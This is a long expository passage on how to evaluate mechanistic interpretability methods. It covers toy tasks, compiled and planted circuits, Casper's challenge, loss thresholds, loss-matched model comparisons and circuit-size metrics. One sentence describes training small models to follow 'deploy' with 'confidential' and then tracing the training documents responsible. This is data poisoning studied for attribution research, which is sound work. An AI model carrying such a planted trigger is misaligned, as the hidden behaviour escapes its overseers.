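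Finally, the task should resemble something that larger models do. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters that made mistakes when generating balanced brackets. Some attention heads and neurons reliably promoted the right token, while others promoted wrong ones, and errors occurred when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones. Steering raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. These models are small by current standards, but they learned about brackets from ordinary text and code. A researcher who had studied only purpose-built bracket classifiers might not have expected several competing mechanisms.

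These requirements conflict because a task with many possible solutions is harder to check, and a task that resembles real use is less likely to have a known algorithm. The common kinds of task involve different compromises.

### Arithmetic and algorithmic tasks

Modular addition, the task used to train the Clock and Pizza networks, is the best-known example. Other examples are sorting, counting, bracket matching and small reasoning problems. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a transformer on a synthetic multi-step reasoning task and identified interpretable mechanisms that it used.

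Tasks such as sorting numbers take little compute, and the researcher controls every input. The correct answers are known, so any remaining loss comes from the network's errors. The drawback is that training still determines the mechanism, so knowing how to sort numbers doesn't settle a disagreement about how a trained network sorts them.

### Networks with a planted circuit

One way around this is to choose the mechanism first and build a network that implements it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in a small language called RASP. Operations on a single position become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

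One program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP layer first marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, so a researcher can look up where each one is stored. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program that checks whether brackets are balanced.

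Researchers can now test methods meant to find mechanisms on transformers compiled from known programs, though this test is rather easy. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the original program from the compiled weights. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Nobody has a comparable decompiler for language models trained in the ordinary way.

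Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that counts "x" tokens went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing performance. But a compressed sorting network stopped following its program. It sorted almost perfectly, yet the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It had apparently switched to a different encoding of each token's target position, so the answer key was no longer exact.

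Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network to have the planted circuit. They run the network on one input but replace the activation of one component with its value from another input. They make the same swap at the matching step of the program, and train the network to give the same output as the program. Components outside the circuit can still affect the output, so they also swap the activations of those components and penalise the network if its output becomes wrong. Training continues until the network passes both kinds of test every time on the validation data.

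The result is a collection of 86 small transformers whose weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping activations, some components outside the planted circuit affected the output. They note that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

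They used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. One of them, ACDC, removes connections and checks whether the output changes. It clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had found by hand for a few tasks, did not show which of the two was better. Researchers still use the collection. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster method on it, and the method found circuits about as accurately as the best existing ones.

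Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that the collection is still useful because a method that fails on it will not work on the largest models. Lindner and colleagues similarly call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar". This argument is mostly right, but a method could also fail because of how these networks are made. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, perhaps because of the demanding training, and suspect that this is why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

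Planted circuits can also contain mistakes. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle consisting of a very deep network with hand-designed weights, which output 0 for almost any text. A student named Alex spent days simplifying it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but he couldn't trace or solve it. He got further by asking what function a puzzle designer would choose. He guessed a hash function, which scrambles text into a number and is very hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 blocks, which resembled the structure of common hash functions. He tried several, and md5 matched.

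Alex had succeeded partly by reasoning about the designer, which would not help with a trained network. He then found that the network computed md5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters, which the designers had not known. If they had graded explanations against their own specification, they would have marked the more accurate one wrong.

### Stories and narrow behaviours

Language models trained only on simple stories are a step closer to real systems. The best-known training set, TinyStories, contains short stories written by larger language models in words a small child would know. A model with a few million parameters can learn from it to write fluent stories. These models have to handle grammar, names and a little plot at once, so superposition and shared components can appear. But nobody can write down the correct probability of every next word in a story, so there is no algorithm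 for the whole task. Researchers can compare the models' overall loss, but to check an explanation they need a smaller behaviour, such as choosing "he" or "she" for a character introduced earlier.

The same approach works for general language models. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour, writes prompts that isolate it, and ignores the rest of the model. Completing the earlier sentence about John giving Mary a drink is a standard example, called indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version of its circuit in one of their networks. One component detects that "John" occurs twice, a second passes this on, and a third promotes every name except the repeated one. Other tasks include picking a number greater than an earlier one and completing the documentation of a Python function. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 such tasks, including their example of closing a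 Python string.

Narrow behaviours are the most realistic option because the model learned them without anyone planting them. Comparisons are also becoming more standardised, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reports on a competition with a track for locating circuits in language models. But there is no known correct circuit to check results against. Gupta and colleagues point out that circuits people have found by hand are not completely faithful, so a method that disagrees with one of them may be right. Researchers also have much more room to choose convenient examples, since a general model has thousands of behaviours and they can report the one that came out cleanly.

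### Casper's challenge

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, tried to remove that choice. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and challenged others to work out the secret rule he had used to label each one's training data. He revealed the rules and reviewed the solutions in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, though the second only "with some reservations". Several other people told Casper they had got stuck.

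The first network sorted images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two classes and was right on about 96% of test images. Casper's rule added up the pixel differences between each image and one particular image of a 1. Images very similar to that 1 or very different from it went into one class, and the rest went into the other.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found one group of neurons that responded to images resembling this 1 and another to images resembling its negative. If either group was active enough, the network chose the first class. Their formula for similarity multiplies corresponding pixels instead of subtracting them. The two formulas rank all images in the same order when the reference image is purely black-and-white, so they had essentially recovered the rule. They also swapped neurons' activations between images that were equivalent under their explanation, and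 about 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

One flaw in the set-up was that Casper published the reference image as a hint, which let one person find the rule by playing with the model without looking inside it. He regrets including the hint, but is confident that the winners didn't need it.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes, with a test accuracy of about 97%. This time the rule was deliberately awkward. It added and subtracted points under conditions such as x² < 200√y, and included a term that depended on the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8. The class depended on whether the total was negative.

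Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find this rule, and argued that nobody could realistically recover it from the network because the network had not learned it. The network relied almost entirely on its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, which stored a compressed map of which regions belonged to which class. The MLP layer combined two parts of the map with something like a logical AND. Attention contributed very little, and the network still got about 93% of the labels right when the researchers fixed attention at its average.

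Casper accepted this as a solution, with the qualification that he had asked for the labelling rule and received an explanation of the network. The explanation is the right target for measuring interpretability. A researcher who scored explanations by their similarity to the rule would have rejected a good one, and might have accepted a correct guess from someone who didn't understand the network at all. It is best to decide before the experiment whether success means finding the rule or explaining the network.

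Casper also draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the second network, which seems to have filled in its answers from nearby examples instead of computing anything like a program. If most networks do this, he argues, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms such as the one for modular addition, and thorough explanations of realistic models will be very hard to get. One network trained on an arbitrary formula is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since the formula had no simpler structure for the network to discover. But it is a good reason not to assume that a network trained on a task with a short program will run that program.

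### Whether toy tasks flatter the methods

More broadly, Casper criticises what he calls "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers choose small models and simple tasks on which their methods are likely to work, then present the results as progress towards understanding large models. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

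Toy tasks make interpretation easier in a way that is hard to correct for. The hardest part of explaining a network is usually thinking of the right hypothesis. Anyone who studies a bracket classifier already has the depth counter in mind and only has to look for it. But people train neural networks mainly for problems they can't write a program for, so in the cases that matter, nobody will start with the right hypothesis. Small networks also allow a person to inspect every component by hand, which hides how much labour the method needs. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which otherwise defends the field, also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of only toy problems that illustrate their methods.

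A reader who replied to Casper argued that toy problems take fewer resources, are open to more people, and isolate one difficulty at a time. The reader added that new ideas often work badly at first, and a standard set of small problems helps researchers decide which ideas deserve more resources. Researchers can later discard solutions that don't scale. Casper maintained that toy problems, along with cherry-picking and poor scalability, had helped make the field relatively unproductive. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he said that benchmarks and real applications give a clearer signal of progress than open-ended exploration.

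A stronger reply is that small networks are harder to explain than the objection suggests, and some remain unexplained. Zhong and colleagues could describe only a minority of their accurate modular-addition networks in clean terms. Li and colleagues found attention heads in tiny bracket classifiers that seemed to do the opposite of their apparent function. AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, exists because even networks that small can be hard to explain fully. A method that fails on these networks seems unlikely to succeed on a model a billion times larger.

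This justifies using small tasks to find out that a method *doesn't* work. It gives much less support to conclusions from success, especially when the same person chose the task, trained the network and judged the explanation. Casper's challenge suggests a fairly easy improvement, which is to have one person set the tasks and another interpret the networks. The interpreter then can't start from the answer or drop the networks that make no sense without reporting them. The tasks should also get harder in steps, and the researchers should report the step at which the explanations stopped working. If a method succeeds on every task, the set was too easy to find the method's limits.

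## Setting the accuracy threshold and matching models on it

Once there is a task, a researcher can give every network a loss and a complexity score, but still needs a rule for comparing networks that differ in both. One rule is the hard threshold L(f) ≤ τ, which discards every network whose loss is too high and ranks the rest by complexity. The alternative is to add the two scores together, for example

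loss + λ · log₁₀(number of nonzero weights)

A lower total is better. The factor λ (lambda) is the amount of extra loss that would be worth accepting to cut the number of weights to a tenth. Here are three invented networks:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Nonzero weights | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total with λ = 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
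| Total with λ = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Result with τ = 0.15 | Second | First | Fails |

The order is A, B, C at λ = 0.01 and C, B, A at λ = 0.1. Network B comes first only if λ is between 0.025 and 0.03. If B's loss were 0.11 instead of 0.10, it would not come first for any λ, because A would beat it below 0.03 and C would beat it above 0.025. A weighted sum can therefore fail to rank a good compromise first at any λ.

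Using a threshold avoids having to choose λ. At τ = 0.15, A and B both pass, and B ranks higher because it has fewer weights. Changing τ can affect which networks pass, but not the order of any two that do. A threshold is also meaningful on its own as a level of accuracy, whereas a suitable λ depends on arbitrary choices such as the base of the logarithm.

The drawback is that the results leave out near misses. Network C fails by only 0.01, the difference between a typical probability of 85% and 86% on the right answer. It has a hundredth of B's weights, so most people would want to know about it. It is therefore better to plot every network, including those that fail, or to repeat the comparison at several thresholds. Gao and colleagues varied the target loss on their coding tasks and found that the sparse model's advantage in circuit size was about the same at every level.

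It is easy to choose λ badly, as a discussion on an online forum shows. In *Help me find a good Hackathon subject*, the organiser of a three-day contest asked for an AI safety topic with a clear evaluation metric. One suggestion was to classify MNIST's handwritten digits and score the entries by a weighted sum like the one above. Somebody proposed choosing λ to make the two terms about equal for a standard network with 60,000 weights and a loss of 0.05, and arrived at λ = 100. But log₁₀ 60,000 is 4.8, so the terms are equal when λ is about 0.01. At λ = 100, halving the number of weights would improve the total by 30, and the loss would hardly matter. A value of 100 makes sense only if it multiplies the loss instead. A simpler contest would ask for 99% accuracy with as few weights as possible, and people had already reached that accuracy with about 2,000.

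Weighted sums are still useful during training, because gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. Madsen and colleagues train their language models on the ordinary task loss plus several interpretability losses, each with its own λ. Gao and colleagues prune by minimising a weighted sum of task loss and circuit size, but they report circuit size at a target loss. They search for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches that loss, which is sometimes very different from the number left by pruning.

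### Choosing the threshold

A loss is hard to judge until you convert it to a probability. If the average loss is L nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right answers is e^(−L), so 0.15 nats corresponds to 86%. Ten answers at 86% have an average loss of 0.15, but so do nine answers at 99% and one at 24%. If there are only two options, 24% on the right one is a mistake, so the same loss is compatible with an accuracy of 100% or 90%. For this reason, it is worth setting a minimum accuracy as well.

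The threshold τ is usually the loss of the best available model plus a margin, as in the definition of the Rashomon set. The margin should be at least as large as the variation in loss between training runs with different random seeds, because otherwise which networks pass will depend on luck.

A 1% difference in loss can matter more than it seems to. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models on TinyStories and fitted a formula to their losses. According to the formula, MLP layers have to be about 30% wider to lower the loss by 1%. Part of the reason is that text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model would have a loss well above zero. A 1% cut in the total loss is therefore more than 1% of the loss that a better model could remove.

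The threshold can also be compared with the loss of a trivial baseline. On a choice between two equally likely answers, giving each a probability of 1/2 yields a loss of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.15 closes 78% of the gap between the baseline and zero loss. On the strings of six brackets, always predicting a 5/64 chance of balance yields a loss of 0.27, so the same threshold closes only 45% of the gap. Because the same loss may be demanding on one task and lax on another, the share of the gap closed is easier to compare across tasks.

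If the model has an intended use, the threshold is best based on that use. Suppose an editor will use the model to close Python strings automatically. If a programmer will tolerate one wrong quotation mark in a hundred before switching the feature off, the threshold should be 99% accuracy on the kind of code that programmer writes. When a study compares training methods for no particular use, as many do, researchers have little choice but to report results for a range of thresholds.

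Loss also depends on how confident a network is, which may have little to do with its mechanism. Gao and colleagues found that their pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, so they rescaled and shifted the logits before measuring the loss, though they say they don't know whether this is principled in general. Without such a correction, two circuits that rank the answers identically could fall on opposite sides of τ. The same correction, or none, should apply to every model in the comparison.

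### How precise an interpretation has to be

An explanation of a network has an accuracy of its own. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* that people can interpret a neural network only at some level of precision. N-grams, which are counts of how often short runs of words occur, are at the coarse end. Runs of three or four words account for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. But these counts predict text less well than GPT-1, a very early language model, and nobody would accept them as an explanation of Llama. At the most precise end, a complete explanation would have to include every accident of training and every memorised example.

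Word counts do so well because most of the fall in loss comes from easy predictions. For example, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained two ordinary language models in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Guessing evenly among 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Their model with 205 million parameters reached 3.14, and their model with 1.3 billion parameters, which also had more training text, reached 2.83. The difference of 0.31 nats is less than 4% of the larger model's improvement over guessing. An explanation could therefore account for 96% of that improvement and leave out everything that makes the larger model better than the smaller one.

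Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often a transformer's predictions match simple statistics of its training text. Each rule looks up the most recent words in the training text and counts what came next. A rule can ignore some of the words or accept any word in their place, so that "the tired dog" also matches "the brown dog". For each case, Nguyen chose the rule closest to the transformer's own prediction. That rule had the same top prediction as the transformer in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because the rule is chosen after seeing the transformer's prediction. A rule chosen in advance would presumably match less often.

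Vaintrob thinks it is too demanding to require an explanation to cover every behaviour that lowers the loss on held-out text. If fans post the same quotation from an obscure story on dozens of websites, it will probably appear in both the training text and the held-out text, and a circuit that memorises it will lower the held-out loss. Few people would call an explanation incomplete for leaving that circuit out.

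Vaintrob suggests using the gap in loss between a model and a much better one as a natural scale. For the model with 205 million parameters, the gap to the larger one would be 0.31 nats. A researcher would then raise the model's loss by about that amount, by mixing random changes to the weights with ordinary training steps, and repeat the interpretability experiment on the degraded model. In theory, this procedure destroys memorised details first, so a finding that still holds afterwards should concern a fairly general mechanism. The method is untested, and Vaintrob concedes that loss may be a poor measure of precision.

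For a language model, the trivial baseline should be an n-gram model rather than random guessing, because the interesting mechanisms are the ones that reduce the loss below what n-grams achieve. Gao and colleagues build the simplest of these statistics into the model by adding a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the last token, so the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies. The table is dense, but its function is already known.

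### The ParityTransformer comparison

Mack and colleagues trained their ordinary models as baselines for the ParityTransformer, which they published in July 2026. It is a GPT-2-style transformer with a bottleneck before every MLP layer. The bottleneck rewrites the incoming vector as a short list of active features, 48 out of more than 30,000 in the simpler version, and then turns the list back into a vector. That vector is the MLP layer's only input, so the layer cannot use anything that isn't on the list. The attention heads have no bottleneck, so this guarantee covers only part of the model. An SAE produces a similar list, but only after the model is trained, and the model never uses it.

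An ordinary bottleneck of this width would need a table of feature directions large enough to bring the model from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion. Mack and colleagues instead compute each direction from the feature's number. They write the number in binary and, for each coordinate, count the ones among a fixed selection of its digits. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive, and one that uses the first and third is negative. With suitable selections, any two directions are almost at right angles. With 2,048 coordinates, the cosine between them stays within 0.05 of zero. The features also form a hierarchy, and below the top level the model scores only those features whose parents are active.

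Mack and colleagues trained dense models to within 1% of the ParityTransformers' validation loss. The two large ParityTransformers differ only in that one had two extra terms in its training loss, and that is the one they tested for interpretability. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

| 1.3 billion parameters | ParityTransformer | ParityTransformer with extra loss terms | Dense model |
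|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 20 billion | 3 billion |
| Validation loss | 2.808 | 2.842 | 2.828 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 38.5% | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 31.1% | 26.4% | 29.3% |

The plain ParityTransformer beats the dense model on every measure listed. The version with the extra terms closely matches the dense model on loss but gets about a tenth fewer of the LAMBADA passages right, so the two models in the interpretability comparison are not equally capable at everything.

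The interpretability results are mixed. Mack and colleagues used SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to compare the ParityTransformer's features with those of two kinds of SAE trained on the dense model. In sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802 and the SAEs 0.786 and 0.769. This narrow lead is less impressive because Mack and colleagues included one of the extra loss terms after it improved sparse probing in pilot experiments. The ParityTransformer also showed almost no feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some of its cases because a more specific one activates instead. But it did worse when a language model had to describe the features, scoring 0.796 against the SAEs' 0.859 and 0.891.

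The ParityTransformer also needed fewer causal edits than the SAEs on all three tasks, where the aim was to flip an answer, such as "he" to "she", by changing as few features as possible. The advantage was smaller for indirect object identification, which depends mostly on attention. Part of the advantage may come from how Mack and colleagues counted edits. One edit to a ParityTransformer can replace one feature with another, which takes two edits in an SAE because each changes the strength of only one feature. The task of picking a number greater than an earlier one also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run.

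According to Mack and colleagues, ParityTransformers with 1.3 billion parameters cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as equally capable dense models. That would be far cheaper than weight sparsity, at 100 to 1,000 times. The estimate multiplies the extra tokens the model needs by the extra time each token takes:

| ParityTransformer | Token ratio | Time per token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8 |
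| 205 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 14 |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19 |

Only the 8 comes from the model with 1.3 billion parameters. The 14 comes from a model about a sixth of that size. The small model with three levels, whose loss was closest to its baseline's, is outside the range.

The token ratio also depends on how the dense model was trained. Training usually ends with a phase when the weight updates shrink and the loss drops quickly. Mack and colleagues stopped one large dense model before that phase, and it needed 6.82 billion tokens to get within 1% of the target. Another got within 1% on a complete schedule of 3 billion tokens. Using the first model as the baseline would have given a ratio below 4 instead of 8. They used the second, which is fairer, but they stopped the small dense model at 2.13 billion tokens of a planned 10 billion.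 A small dense model with a complete schedule would probably have needed fewer tokens, so the ratios of 14 and 19 are probably too low.

### Holding the baseline back

In a loss-matched comparison, the researcher has to handicap the dense model, which would otherwise reach a lower loss than the interpretable one. Mack and colleagues did this by training their interpretable model, the ParityTransformer, on almost seven times as much text as the dense model. Some of the differences between the two models' features may therefore come from the extra text and not from the bottleneck.

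It is hard to say which model this favours, because more training text could improve one measure of interpretability and worsen another. In another experiment, Mack and colleagues trained small ParityTransformers to follow the word "deploy" with "confidential", then used the models' features to search for the training documents that had caused this. Searches using a model trained on 20 billion tokens generally found more of those documents than searches using one trained on 10 billion, which suggests that features improve with more text. But Gao and colleagues found that longer training generally made the circuits in their weight-sparse models larger, even as the loss improved.

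A second dense model, trained on all 20 billion tokens, would help settle the matter. Its loss would be too low for a fair match, but if the ParityTransformer did better than both dense models, neither loss nor the amount of text would be likely to explain the difference. If the ParityTransformer did better than only the dense model trained on less text, less of the difference could be attributed to the bottleneck.

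Researchers can also match a dense model to a sparse one by making the dense model smaller. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of their models on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. Their main sparse model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active can fire on any token. A dense model with an eighth as many neurons reached the same loss. A language model then described a sample of neurons from each and used the descriptions to predict which pieces of text would activate them. The predictions scored 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for the small dense model, where guessing gives 0.5.

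Shrinking the baseline introduces another confound, because a network with fewer neurons may have to represent more features with each one. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a dense model with all 8,192 neurons per layer, which had a lower loss than the sparse model and scored 0.667. The sparse model did far better than both, so neither its width nor its loss can explain much of the gap.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether sparse models are easier to describe, but they analyzed their dense models differently. Korznikov and colleagues compared the neurons of sparse and dense models directly, although a dense model's neurons are usually mixtures of features. Mack and colleagues first used an SAE to separate the mixtures, and found the dense model easier to describe. A researcher should try the best available tools on a dense model before concluding that it is hard to interpret.

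### What else to match

Models can differ in parameter count as well as in loss and data. Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models with the same backbone, optimiser and number of steps, but the parts that make some of them interpretable raised the parameter count from 4.2 million to as much as 9.8 million. If one of the larger models has a lower loss, the extra parameters may be the reason. One can check this by widening the plain model until the parameter counts match and seeing whether the gap in loss closes.

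Matching models on size alone is not enough either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that roughly 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with about 1% in a dense model of comparable size. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser without making it larger raises its loss. Some of the gain in interpretability may therefore have come from giving up accuracy, and the percentages are hard to judge without the models' losses.

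Two models usually can't be matched on both compute and loss. The money spent training a ParityTransformer would buy about eight times as much training for a dense model as that model needs to reach the same loss. Comparing the two at equal compute helps a developer with a fixed budget decide which to build. That is a different question from the one an equal-loss comparison answers, so it is worth reporting separately. A baseline whose loss was still falling steeply when training stopped is one sign that compute wasn't matched.

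Overall loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models can match on it and differ on the task under study, as the LAMBADA scores show. Gao and colleagues address this by matching models twice, first on overall loss and then on each task. They also compared sparse and dense models token by token and found that both did poorly on mostly the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as that between two dense models with different random seeds. A much weaker correlation would suggest that the models reached the same average by being good at different things.

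Random seeds are easy to neglect. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their models with one seed, which removes a difference between the models but doesn't show how much the scores would change with another seed. The confidence interval for the sparse model's score, 0.82 to 0.91, covers only the variation from choosing which 100 neurons to describe. The gap to the nearest dense model is 0.2, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. But a smaller lead, such as the ParityTransformer's 0.802 to 0.786 in sparse probing, could easily disappear if both models were retrained with a different seed.

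## Measuring the size of the mechanism

Once two models match on loss, a researcher still has to measure C(f), the complexity of each. The usual way is to count the parts that carry out a behaviour. To understand the behaviour, a researcher has to work out what each part does and how it affects the others, so fewer parts should mean less work. The string-closing circuit has nine edges, few enough to follow by hand, but Gao and colleagues point out that some earlier circuits built from SAE features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

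The count covers one behaviour at a time, so a large model can still score well if each behaviour depends on a few parts that are easy to separate from the rest.

### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron is connected to every channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections during training. They trained models similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, on Python code written by other language models. After every training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still gets an update at the next step, and it can become nonzero again if that update is large enough.

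Gao and colleagues began with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, because the networks learned better that way. They left each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights so that it was less likely to go dead. They also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter of those at each node location.

A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of channels, and the network has little capacity to use more neurons than a concept needs. The hope is that a person can name what each neuron does.

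### Finding the smallest circuit that does the job

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. Four of them give the flavour:

| Task | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | Single or double quotation mark | The mark that opened the string |
| Tracking a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether the variable is a set or a string |
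| Closing a list | One bracket or two | How deeply the list is nested |
| Writing a loop | `in` or `:` | Whether it is a `for` loop or a `while` loop |

For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with a loss of 0.15. These nodes are so fine-grained that a single neuron reading from one residual channel and writing to another accounts for three nodes and two edges.

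The search puts a switch on every node. When a switch is off, the node's activation is fixed at its average over the training text. Each switch has an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and is on when that number is positive. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. A small change in the number usually doesn't flip the switch, so the true gradient is usually zero. The search instead computes the gradient as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. The same switches apply to every prompt and every position, so a circuit has to work for the whole task.

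Early attempts at this search generally gave poor results, so Gao and colleagues retuned its settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. The tuned search still kept a few nodes that hardly affected the loss, but it found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. A better search might find an even smaller circuit, so the measured size is an upper limit, and comparing two models is fair only if both get an equally thorough search. A circuit can also reach the target loss without working the way the full model does, so whether it works the same way has to be checked separately.

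### The circuit that closes a string

The string-closing circuit shows what the score counts. In the training code, an opening round bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token, so the model sees either `("` or `('`. It then works in four steps:

1. The embedding of `("` writes to one residual channel and the embedding of `('` writes to another.
2. The two neurons in the first MLP layer, one that detects a quotation mark and one that gives its type, each read both channels and write to a new one.
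3. The attention head locates the opening mark by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position. The query is a positive constant, and the key comes from the detector.
4. The head copies the *value* at that position, which comes from the type neuron, to the end of the string.

OpenAI counts five residual channels here: two from the embeddings, two from the neurons and one from the head. The published totals of 12 nodes and 9 edges fit the following tally, which is a reconstruction from the description:

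| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP layer reads two channels, each of which feeds both neurons | 2 | 4 |
| Two neurons, each with a connection to one output channel | 2 | 2 |
| The MLP layer writes to two channels | 2 | 0 |
| The head reads two channels, one for the key and one for the value | 2 | 2 |
| Query, key and value, with the value connected to the output | 3 | 1 |
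| The head writes to one channel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The query needs no edge because it is constant. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did.

### Averaging over tasks

The final score for a model is the geometric mean of the number of edges across its circuits. For three circuits, this means multiplying the three sizes and taking the cube root. Here are invented sizes for two models:

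| Edges in the circuit for | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 10 | 100 |
| Closing a list | 40 | 400 |
| Tracking a variable | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Arithmetic mean | 850 | 700 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 400 |

Model A's geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 40 × 2,500, which is 100. Its circuits are ten times smaller than model B's on two tasks and about one and a half times larger on the third. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the third task, so it ranks model B as simpler. A tenfold reduction on one task lowers the geometric mean by the same factor whether the circuit shrinks from 100 edges to 10 or from 10,000 to 1,000, so no single task dominates. The geometric mean therefore makes sense when some tasks need far larger circuits than others.

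The geometric mean can also hide a circuit that is too large for anyone to read. Model A's score of 100 looks manageable, but one of its circuits has 2,500 edges. If a model solved one task with no edges, its score would be zero however large its other circuits were. The size for each task is therefore worth publishing alongside the average.

Part of the roughly 16-fold gap in this score between the sparse and dense models may come from the search method, which removes nodes and not individual edges. Suppose a circuit has ten channels that feed ten neurons. In a dense model, all 100 weights between them are nonzero and count as edges, even if the task needs only 30. In a sparse model, training has already removed most of the unneeded weights. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones, though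 it is hard to guess by how much.

### Other ways to measure size

The edge count only works if two circuits have the same kind of node. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, needed a measure that could compare circuits made of whole layers with circuits made of neurons. They use a weighted edge count:

|C| = sum over all edges (u, v) in C of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

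Here u and v are components such as attention heads or MLP layers, N_u is the set of neurons (single coordinates of a component's output) in u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. If the circuit includes 192 of a component's 768 neurons, each edge from that component counts as 0.25 edges, so three such edges add 0.75 to the total. Mueller and colleagues then divide the total by the number of possible edges in the model to get a percentage.

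Under this rule, including a node means including all its outgoing edges, so an MLP layer that could feed 50 later components adds 50 to the count, even if only one of those connections matters. The benchmark measures the gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and averages the results. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, a gradient-based method scored 0.03 when used to select edges and 0.27 when used to select nodes, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. Mueller and colleagues think node-level circuits do badly because each node adds so many edges.

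Percentages are also misleading when models differ in size, and the absolute number of edges in a circuit matters more to a reader. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits took up 30.9% of the edges in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters but only 2.8% in one with 1.4 billion. The larger model's circuits aren't necessarily easier to read. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the percentage can fall while the circuit itself grows.

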